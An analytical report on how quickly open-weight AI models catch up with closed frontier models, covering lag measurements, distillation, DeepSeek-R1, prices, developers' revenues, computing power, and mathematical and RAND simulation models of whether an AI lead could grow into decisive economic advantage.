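The leading American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mainly sell closed models, which customers can use only through an app or a paid connection called an API. Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and run the model on their own or rented computers. The time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones roughly measures how fast imitation erodes a lead in AI.

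### How far behind the open models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. On that index, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch had earlier estimated the lag at three months. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, almost eight points above Kimi K2.6, though Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two scores overlap.

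*The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by the browser maker Mozilla, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete and finds that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. For open models, it doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones within a year, which is probably a reason to distrust the trends.

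*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for individual releases by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to when the developer published the open model's weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days. Measuring the lag at release understates the average, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. It was the best open model on 3 December, when its lag had reached 93 days.

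*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the period into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. It uses different tests for each era instead of one scale throughout, because developers soon master any test and researchers replace it. A closed developer jumps ahead at the start of an era, and others then work out how it did so. With each new era, open models took half as long as before to match the closed model that began it.

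That trend is based on three data points, and the choice of models and tests was partly subjective. The trend can also hold while the gap between open and closed models stays the same or widens, because closed developers have usually released something better by the time an open model matches the closed model that began an era.

General tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The open models' lag was about twice as long on the private tests, probably because developers tune their models to public tests or the questions end up in the training data. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* looked specifically at hacking and other cyber skills, as did an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute described in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching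 up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Source | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General capability on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
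| Epoch AI | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| AI Security Institute | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |

Even ten months is short compared with the 3.4 years that rivals took to enter the market for a new product in Agarwal and Gort's study. A leading closed developer's nearest rivals are usually other closed developers, whose models may be less than four months behind.

The lag depends on both what developers can build and what they choose to publish. The best American open model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's measure, but American companies were selling much better closed models. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the measured lag would grow even if their skills did not change.

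### How competitors catch up

Developers learn a good deal from published research. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper that anyone could read. The leading companies now publish less about their methods, but competitors can still learn from a successful product which approach is worth copying.

Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. The eight researchers who introduced the transformer all later left Google, and several founded AI companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. California, where many AI companies are based, generally does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor.

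Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many questions, records its answers and preferably its reasoning, and trains a second model to produce similar text. This is cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers.

In its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested how much distillation helps. Its researchers trained a smaller model on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1, and it solved 72.6% of the problems on a mathematics competition for American school students. When they instead gave the small model the kind of training used for R1, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems, it solved 47%.

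Distillation requires access to the stronger model, whose owner can hide its reasoning, block suspicious accounts or refuse to release it. The copy may also be weak on subjects not covered by the questions put to the stronger model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, considers the cost and effectiveness of distillation unresolved and thinks the long-term value of a developer's private data depends on them.

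### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days later. R1 performed about as well as o1 on mathematical and scientific problems.

DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Because other companies could download R1 and sell access to it, competition kept R1's price close to the cost of renting the chips to run it.

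The reported training costs were also low. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, and the cost of the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1 at another $294,000. Outside estimates for earlier frontier models include $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. But later analysts doubted DeepSeek's figures, which leave out earlier research and failed experiments and so don't measure the cost of imitating a frontier developer from scratch.

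How much DeepSeek's R1 relied on OpenAI's models is disputed. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. DeepSeek later said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it collected contained some of them. DeepSeek could not have copied o1's full reasoning from the API, because OpenAI hid that reasoning.

Investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips than they had expected. Between 24 and 27 January, the chip designer Nvidia's share price fell 17%. Taboga warns that companies were also publishing their earnings at the time, so R1 may not explain the whole fall. Over the next eighteen months, use of open models rose sharply, but use of closed models also grew and demand for AI chips did not decline.

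The stock market reacted differently to Kimi K3 in July 2026. K3 was also close to the frontier, but Moonshot charged roughly half as much as OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much smaller discount than DeepSeek's. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6%, while shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers of competing models, fell 35% and 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which develop AI models but also own large cloud and consumer businesses, lost little. Moonshot soon had to stop accepting new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them.

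Taboga concludes that open models move rents to other parts of the industry instead of eliminating them. A company that owns only a model is vulnerable once a similar one is free, while a company with customers, data centres or other products can still profit. This is Teece's argument about complementary assets. However, the evidence comes from a few days of trading in which chip shares were falling generally and fighting between the United States and Iran had resumed.

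### Falling prices and customers who stay

Mozilla estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or by about two-thirds a year. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger fall, about 1,000-fold, for models that match the best of 2023. Such estimates depend heavily on the test used to judge whether a cheap new model is as good as an expensive old one. Prices can also rise, as they did in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times.

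Demirer and colleagues used data from Microsoft's cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models. They found that the most popular model usually held first place for only a few months. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point in 2025. None of the ten leading models at the end of the year had existed ten months earlier.

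Open models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but they had less than 30% of OpenRouter's traffic in 2025. Customers evidently valued something the tests did not measure. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that businesses pay high prices for important tasks, while hobbyists look for the cheapest model that works.

Customers can switch models easily, but many do not. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps commonly used several models at once. Fradkin's later study with Demirer, which had data on individual firms, found that the share using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms still sent over 90% of their requests to a single model, so they were probably experimenting with the others. When Anthropic released a new version of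 its Sonnet model, most users of the new version came from older ones.

The study also estimated how customers respond to price, using daily price differences between providers that offered the same model. A 10% price cut increased a provider's sales by only slightly more than 10%, a weak response for an identical product. The estimate covers only the short run, and customers may respond more over several months.

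Open models have gained ground since then. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open by August 2026, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than large companies that buy directly from a developer do. Open models' share of revenue can also be much smaller than their share of tokens. If they had 70% of the tokens and charged a tenth as much per token as closed models, they would receive 19% of the revenue.

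Large American companies use Chinese models too. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They say companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

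American companies have shown that a business can run on a foreign model without its developer's continuing permission, since nobody can take back weights that a company has already downloaded. This is fairly encouraging for a country that does not build frontier AI, but the developer can stop publishing new weights, and a model that nobody updates would soon fall behind.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

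OpenAI was the first mover in chatbots for the general public with ChatGPT. Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, a few months later and concentrated on business customers. Anthropic now has higher revenue than OpenAI and much smaller losses.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.8 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 45% | about 50% |
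| Operating loss, including the cost of paying staff in shares | $0.57 billion | about $13.5 billion |

Anthropic's revenue and growth in the table come from *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026), and OpenAI's come from *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* (The Information). Both losses come from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that its revenue in the first half of the year was more than 13 times that of a year earlier. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors could convert into shares. Excluding the cost of share-based pay and charitable gifts, Anthropic made an operating profit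 of $1.6 billion, or about 10% of revenue. This margin was 19% in the second quarter and 11% in the third.

OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026 and another $40 billion more in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its sales also stopped growing after September. Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) attributes this largely to the disappointing debut of the company's newest model, GPT-6.2.

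Together the two companies lost about $14 billion in the third quarter on revenue of about $27 billion, so as a pair they are not yet earning a rent. But much of their spending is on developing future models, which is more like an investment than a running cost. If those models sell well, that spending will lead to later profits.

Investors expect large profits from Anthropic. It raised $81.3 billion in November 2026, a record for an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). By early December the stock market valued the company at $1.4 trillion, of which roughly $200 billion was cash. At a discount rate of 10%, justifying the remaining $1.2 trillion would require profits of $120 billion a year forever, or smaller initial profits that grew. For comparison, Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. Investors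 may be right, but Nordhaus used their similar optimism in the late 1990s as his example of the alchemist fallacy.

Open models limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge even when few customers use them, as Patience argues. A customer will pay no more for a closed model than the cost of using an open one plus the value of whatever the closed model does better. If a company can do a job for $10 with an open model, and a closed model's better work is worth another $30 to it, the closed model's developer can charge up to $40. Once an open model matches that work, the developer can charge only about $10.

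### Chips, cloud services and computing power

Much of the revenue from AI models goes to the companies that supply computing power. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter of 2026, or 48 cents for every dollar of revenue. Anthropic has also signed contracts worth $630 billion with suppliers including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. About 70% of that amount is non-cancellable, so the suppliers will receive that portion whether or not Anthropic keeps its lead. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for users.

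Nvidia earns very large profits, but some other suppliers are struggling. Shares in CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to rent out AI chips, fell by 15.5% on one day in October 2026 as investors anticipated higher interest rates. The yield on some of the company's bonds rose above 15%.

Computing power is much harder to copy than a model. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, but Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work.

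This compares two sites rather than two countries, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. Still, Chinese developers stay within several months of the frontier despite such a disadvantage in computing power. Either frontier models need less computing power than American companies spend on them, or imitating existing models saves a great deal of it.

A disadvantage in computing power matters more once a model is in use. If two countries had equally good models but one had 14 times as much computing power, it could run about 14 times as many copies. AI may therefore repeat the pattern described by Comin and Mestieri, in which countries adopt a technology at similar times but diverge in how much they use it. Demand for computing power already seems to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

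### Why a lead of a few months can be valuable

The value of a four-month lead depends on how fast AI improves. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the length of tasks these models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can complete tasks slightly more than twice as long. If the length doubled once a year, a model with the same lead could complete tasks only 26% longer.

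A model that trails by a few months can be much less capable than the best one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, an open model that scored 51 on a general index in June 2026. It matched a closed model that was only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model by then scored 60.

Customers pay for this difference only when they need it. In Mozilla's comparison, open and closed models could both do tasks that take a person less than eight hours, and neither could reliably do tasks of more than twelve hours. Customers had a reason to pay more for closed models only if their tasks fell between those lengths. As models improve, that range moves up to longer tasks, which are often worth more.

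A company can also keep a lead by renewing it, as Samsung did with memory chips. If the rent from one model halved every four months, its decay rate would be about 208% a year, ten times Nordhaus's figure. But his formula for the profit margin also depends on how quickly costs fall. If they fall as fast as Mozilla's price for GPT-4-level models, a continuous rate of about 109% a year, and innovators initially keep 7% of each saving, the formula gives a margin of about 8% of cost, compared with 0.5% for the American economy as a whole. A company can therefore earn good profits despite fast imitation, but only if it keeps producing the improvements.

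The true lead may be longer than any of these estimates, because researchers can compare only the models they can test. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, so for seven months outsiders greatly underestimated what the company could do. Epoch AI's data list a Google DeepMind system for mathematical research as unreleased, with no score. Open developers also have unpublished models, so the true lead could also be shorter than estimated. But while a model is unreleased, rivals cannot distil it, and its developer can use it for its own research.

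All of this evidence is about AI before AGI. Today's developers earn money mainly by selling access to their models, which lets customers keep much of the benefit and gives competitors something to copy. A company with AGI might earn more by keeping it private and using it itself. Anthropic already hopes to have AI do much of the work of improving AI. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), this is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if this effort fails.

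## Mathematical models of a lead that grows

If AI comes to do much of the work of improving AI, a lead of a few months might widen instead of eroding. No earlier technology could do its own research, so researchers can't settle the question from the history of electricity and computing and have turned to mathematical models. The models' results depend mainly on whether progress speeds up as AI improves and on how much of the leader's progress reaches its rivals.

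### Two rivals on the same path

Suppose one country has twice the output of another and both grow at the same exponential rate. Their outputs take equally long to double, so the first country's output stays twice the second's.

Tom Davidson, who works at the research organisation Forethought, contrasts this with hyperbolic growth in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If AI and robots could do all work, a country could spend its output on making more of them, and they would produce still more output to spend. Growth would then speed up as the economy became larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much. He illustrates the idea with a simple equation for output after t years:

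**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)**

Here Y₀ is the country's output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so the larger of two countries always grows faster. If they start with outputs of 1 and 2, they develop as follows:

| k × t | Smaller country | Larger country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 10 | 6 |
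| 0.49 | 1.96 | 100 | 51 |

At kt = 0.5 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so it must stop being accurate before then.

The smaller country is on the same path and reaches each level of output a fixed time after the larger one. The ratio of their outputs rises because the larger country grows by a larger and larger factor in that time. If growth slows, perhaps because technology approaches physical limits, the smaller country will catch up. The leader gains a lasting advantage only if it uses the interval to block its rival or to take something that the rival can't get later.

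### When AI improves its own software

In a software intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while running on a fixed stock of chips. Daniel Eth and Davidson gave a condition for this in 2025. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains the equation behind models of this kind.

Suppose that software becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research then speeds up, but by less than double, because researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. This speedup can be written as a factor of 2^s. Meanwhile the easy discoveries run out, so each doubling of efficiency makes the next one 2^f times harder. Progress accelerates if s is larger than f. Eth and Davidson express this requirement for an explosion as s/f > 1, where s/f is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles.

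The condition also determines what happens to a lead. Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| s − f | Time needed for each doubling | Leader's first ten doublings take | Leader's advantage at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter each time | 35 months | 8 times |
| 0 | constant | 60 months | 2 times |
| −0.2 | 15% longer each time | 121 months | 1.2 times |

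Even if AI did all the research on AI, the gap would shrink if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. Researchers have tried to estimate from past progress whether s exceeds f, but the answer remains uncertain.

This kind of model also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace one excellent researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls this implausible, since no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than one of the field's best researchers. Its own model separates efficiency (research output per unit of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do). A leader might therefore pull ahead because its AI could do tasks that its rival's AI could not do at all.

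Ord points out that each round of self-improvement takes time, because developers need months to design and train a new model. Capability could become infinite by a particular date only if the rounds shortened towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely. But a lead can widen even if the rounds don't shorten. If successive six-month rounds multiplied capability by 2, 4, 8 and 16, a rival one round behind would trail by those same factors. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and so to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

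Both rivals in these examples work alone, but Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, considers improvements that spread between developers. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one used in epidemiology. It equals the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. When the number is above one, a small improvement leads to larger ones, and when it is below one, the effects die out. In his basic model, hiring more staff or buying more computing power speeds up progress without changing this number. The number can fall below one as ideas run out, so explosive progress may be temporary.

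Burtsev shows that a group of developers can have a reproduction number above one even when no single developer does. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.5 from each other's. Together they reach 1.2, so progress accelerates. But if one laboratory is slightly ahead, the difference between them has a reproduction number of only 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in his equations (ignoring delays), so the lead fades. An intelligence explosion can therefore happen while the leader's advantage shrinks. In this symmetrical case, the lead grows only if the number from a laboratory's own improvements exceeds the number from its rival's by more than one.

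### Whether one country could outgrow the world

Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. He sets aside the possibility of other countries using force to stop it. In the simplest model of hyperbolic growth, the country that starts out largest eventually passes that 99% share, though output would need to double every couple of years or faster.

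That version assumes that countries don't trade. Countries that trade with each other grow together, so the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one member. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if the rest of the world formed a bloc, it would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that to succeed this way, a country needs more than half of world output or must join a bloc that has it. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

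He thinks that AI could take the United States past half of world output on its own. By his figures, Britain's share increased eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar increase would take the American share to about 70%. On Maddison's estimates, however, a gain relative to the rest of the world like Britain's between 1820 and 1870 would take the United States only to about 38%. Some of Britain's rise came before 1820, so 38% is probably too low, but the precedent doesn't clearly support a share above half.

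No country is self-sufficient, either. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out for itself how to make many things, including ASML's lithography machines. Davidson is unconvinced by this objection, arguing that if the break cut everyone's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If output were doubling every year, the country would soon make up the loss. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of leaving to negotiate better terms.

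But the break may cut the leader's output by a larger share than the other side's if the rest of the world holds most of the scarce inputs. If the leader starts with 60% of world output and loses two-thirds of its output while the rest of the world loses half, both sides end up with the same output and the leader no longer has a majority.

Davidson takes diffusion much more seriously because followers can copy what a leader has to discover, as Japan and China did during their rapid twentieth-century growth. He thinks OpenAI made reasoning models much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 and showing how its performance improved with more computation. Customers can also distil an AI they pay to use, and they can take chips and robots apart.

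To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to block many profitable sales. The pressure to sell would be strong because most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are in other countries. For example, an American AI could show German workers how to build better robots in German factories, and both sides would gain. If several AI companies competed for this work, the German factory owners might receive most of the profit, as Teece's account of complementary assets would predict. The robots would also be in Germany, where they could build more robots.

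Finally, outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 people with equal resources can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join. Davidson thinks this worry is unlikely to stop a country whose government can prevent its regions from breaking away, or a bloc united by an ideology such as democracy.

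He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks it most likely that the United States and its allies would do so against authoritarian countries, by extending their existing export controls on chips. A small group that had seized power might also try.

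Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks that much less effort would be needed. People leak, spy and reverse-engineer products at a human pace. If AI made a country's progress 100 times faster, rivals would still need months or years to copy a product, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also become rarer once AI systems did the research, because few people would know the secrets and human spies couldn't get hired as researchers.

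Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and could use it to copy faster. He also thinks that selling and publishing spread more technology than spying does. Kokotajlo's argument is strongest if the follower has much weaker AI for the whole period that matters. Both accept that a six-month lead during a very fast intelligence explosion could be enormous, but Davidson expects software progress to level off eventually. The follower would then have AI about as good as the leader's, though this could come too late if the leader had already built enough industry.

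Davidson makes a similar calculation for a single company. Suppose a company had a monopoly on the best AI and bought $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's robots could double its capital every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson initially estimated that, soon after AGI, doubling would take about a year, and he thought it possible but unlikely that the company would outgrow the rest of the world. He later found this more plausible, because the company's AI would have improved greatly by the end of a software explosion.

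A country with a temporary lead in technology could make its advantage permanent by claiming most of the solar system's resources before others caught up. Space has far more resources than the Earth, and less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources.

### RAND's model of two competing blocs

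Davidson treats diffusion as something a leader either blocks or doesn't. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Tobias Sytsma instead models how fast it happens and asks whether other forces can act faster. RAND's model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, compares how good their AI is; the deployment gap, z, how widely they use it; and the hardware gap, h, how much computing infrastructure they have. The gaps are natural logarithms of ratios, so zero means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

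The leader begins with a temporary head start that lasts between three months and two years. After the head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows:

**change in x = λ₁·x + β·(z or h, whichever is smaller)**

**change in z = ρ·x + λ₂·z − τ·(z − h, if positive)**

**change in h = μ·y + λ₃·h**

Here y is the gap in income per person. When investment adjusts quickly, y is equal to x + z, or to x + h if hardware limits deployment. When investment adjusts slowly, the income gap takes longer to open. Sytsma chose a wide range for each constant:

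| Constant | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Effect of a technology lead on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | Effect of a deployment lead on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | Effect of a hardware lead on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income expands hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
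| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative λ means a lead erodes by itself, which is how the model represents diffusion. The negative values have some basis in evidence, such as how quickly research loses its value, how fast smartphones spread and how long it takes to build a chip factory. β and ρ have no precedent, so RAND used the whole range from zero to one.

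RAND identifies three ways for the lead to keep growing. The most direct is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI helps the leader improve its AI, making λ₁ positive. Since λ₂ and λ₃ are always negative, any positive λ₁ within these ranges makes the gaps diverge.

A development flywheel can produce the same result even if leads in technology and deployment would each erode by themselves. Wider use provides data and experience that improve the technology, and better technology encourages wider use. When hardware is plentiful and λ₁ is negative, the lead grows if

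**β·ρ > λ₁·λ₂**

If both leads would erode by 20% a year, the right-hand side is 0.04, so β and ρ only have to exceed 0.2. If both are 0.3, a leader that starts with twice the technology and deployment would have a fourfold lead in both after about seven years and a 16-fold lead after 14.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can build a hardware moat. It spends its higher income on chips and data centres, which allow wider use, better technology and still more income. With a negative λ₁, the lead grows if

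**β·μ > λ₁·(λ₃ + μ)**

RAND chose its range for μ to match AI infrastructure spending of 0.3% to 10% of national income. If leads in technology and hardware again erode by 20% a year, the hardware moat works at 10% of national income when β is above 0.2, but at 5% it needs a β above 0.6. Below about 3.3% it can't work at all within RAND's ranges. RAND estimates that AI infrastructure currently takes a few tenths of a percent of world output, counting only spending on cloud services. The hardware moat therefore requires spending closer to that of a wartime mobilisation than to present levels.

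In RAND's model, slow investment delays the growth of the income gap but doesn't stop a lead from growing when hardware is plentiful. A country with inefficient capital markets could still gain a decisive economic advantage if the feedback between technology and use were strong enough.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen constants, covering 20 years each time. He classified a run as convergent if its constants implied that the gaps would eventually close, and separately counted runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's.

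| Length of head start | Convergent, fast investment | Convergent, slow investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes a 100-fold gap more common but hardly affects how many runs converge. The head start affects how large the gap is by year 20, but the constants alone determine whether the lead eventually grows or shrinks.

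In about half of the runs (2,024), the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. A gap that large requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for 20 years. If the leader then spent 10% of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire income.

Of these 2,024 runs, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ₁. The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the others and the development flywheel for two. The flywheel condition is easy to meet because β·ρ averages 0.25, while λ₁·λ₂ averages about 0.03 when λ₁ is negative. But hardware usually becomes scarce as deployment grows, and further growth then depends on the moat. RAND's summary gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though the fastest explosions took three years.

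### How much the assumptions determine

RAND describes decisive economic advantage as a robust possibility because it appears across a wide range of assumptions. But Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which built a self-reinforcing technology lead into about 62% of the runs, and all of those runs diverge. About half the runs produced 100-fold gaps, but this is therefore weak evidence of how likely such a gap is in reality.

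About 78% of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that technology leads will reinforce themselves, but accepts everything else in the model, should expect a 100-fold gap about 13% of the time. At a 50% chance, the figure is about 42%. The model shows how much the outcome depends on λ₁, but it can't provide the value of λ₁.

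Sytsma derived the upper limit of 0.50 from work by Eth and Davidson. AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every six months, a continuous growth rate of 1.4 a year. He assumed that automating AI research would make this four times as fast, adding three times the current rate. He also assumed that half of software progress would matter for the technology gap, and that a quarter of the leader's extra progress would not spread to the follower. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.53, which he rounded down. The calculation applies only if the leader alone automates its research. If both blocs do so at about the same time, as the small gaps between today's developers suggest they might, there is much less reason to expect a positive λ₁.

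The estimate also seems to measure something different from λ₁. The figure of 0.53 is the extra growth in the leader's technology each year, whatever the size of its lead, whereas the equation multiplies λ₁ by the size of the lead. The two agree only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead. Beyond that, the lead grows faster in the model than the estimate implies. With λ₁ at 0.5, a twofold technology lead becomes 100-fold in less than four years even without the other feedbacks, and after 20 years the ratio has more than 6,000 digits. Growth that fast is unrealistic, so the model is more useful for judging whether a lead grows than how large it becomes.

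RAND concedes part of this point. In the model, the follower's ability to catch up doesn't improve as the gap widens, although a backward country often has more to copy. RAND notes that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and those that did would level off at a very large but finite gap. But the gap might not be very large. If λ₁ started at 0.1 and fell by 0.05 for each unit of x, a technology lead with no help from deployment would stop growing when the leader was about seven times ahead.

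About 28% of all runs diverged but did not reach a 100-fold gap. In these runs, the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's after 20 years. A follower might barely notice a gap that grew this slowly, and would have decades to respond. These runs and the convergent ones together make up about half of the total.

Sytsma reports that changing the threshold to 50-fold, or varying the constants in his example scenarios by 20%, made little difference to his results. These checks don't test the assumption that λ₁ is more likely to be positive than negative, which has the greatest effect on the headline result.

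### Whether a late response can work

Sytsma also took the runs that reached a 100-fold gap and tested what would have happened if the follower had acted once the leader was five times richer. In one response, full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research, learning from deployment and hardware construction. In another, ecosystem containment, the follower tries to limit the spread of the leader's AI in other countries, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules.

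| Response at a five-fold gap | 100-fold gaps avoided, positive λ₁ | 100-fold gaps avoided, negative λ₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs. Denial works well there because it weakens several links in the chain from income to hardware to better technology. In an intelligence explosion, even strong denial usually delays the 100-fold gap by only about a year.

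That failure partly reflects the mild intervention RAND assumed. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, so it can stop a technology lead from reinforcing itself only if λ₁ started below 0.06. Values below 0.06 make up 12% of the positive range, which is close to the 12% of cases in which strong denial succeeded. A policy that could halt the leader's automated research would presumably do much better, but we can't tell from the model whether any such policy exists.

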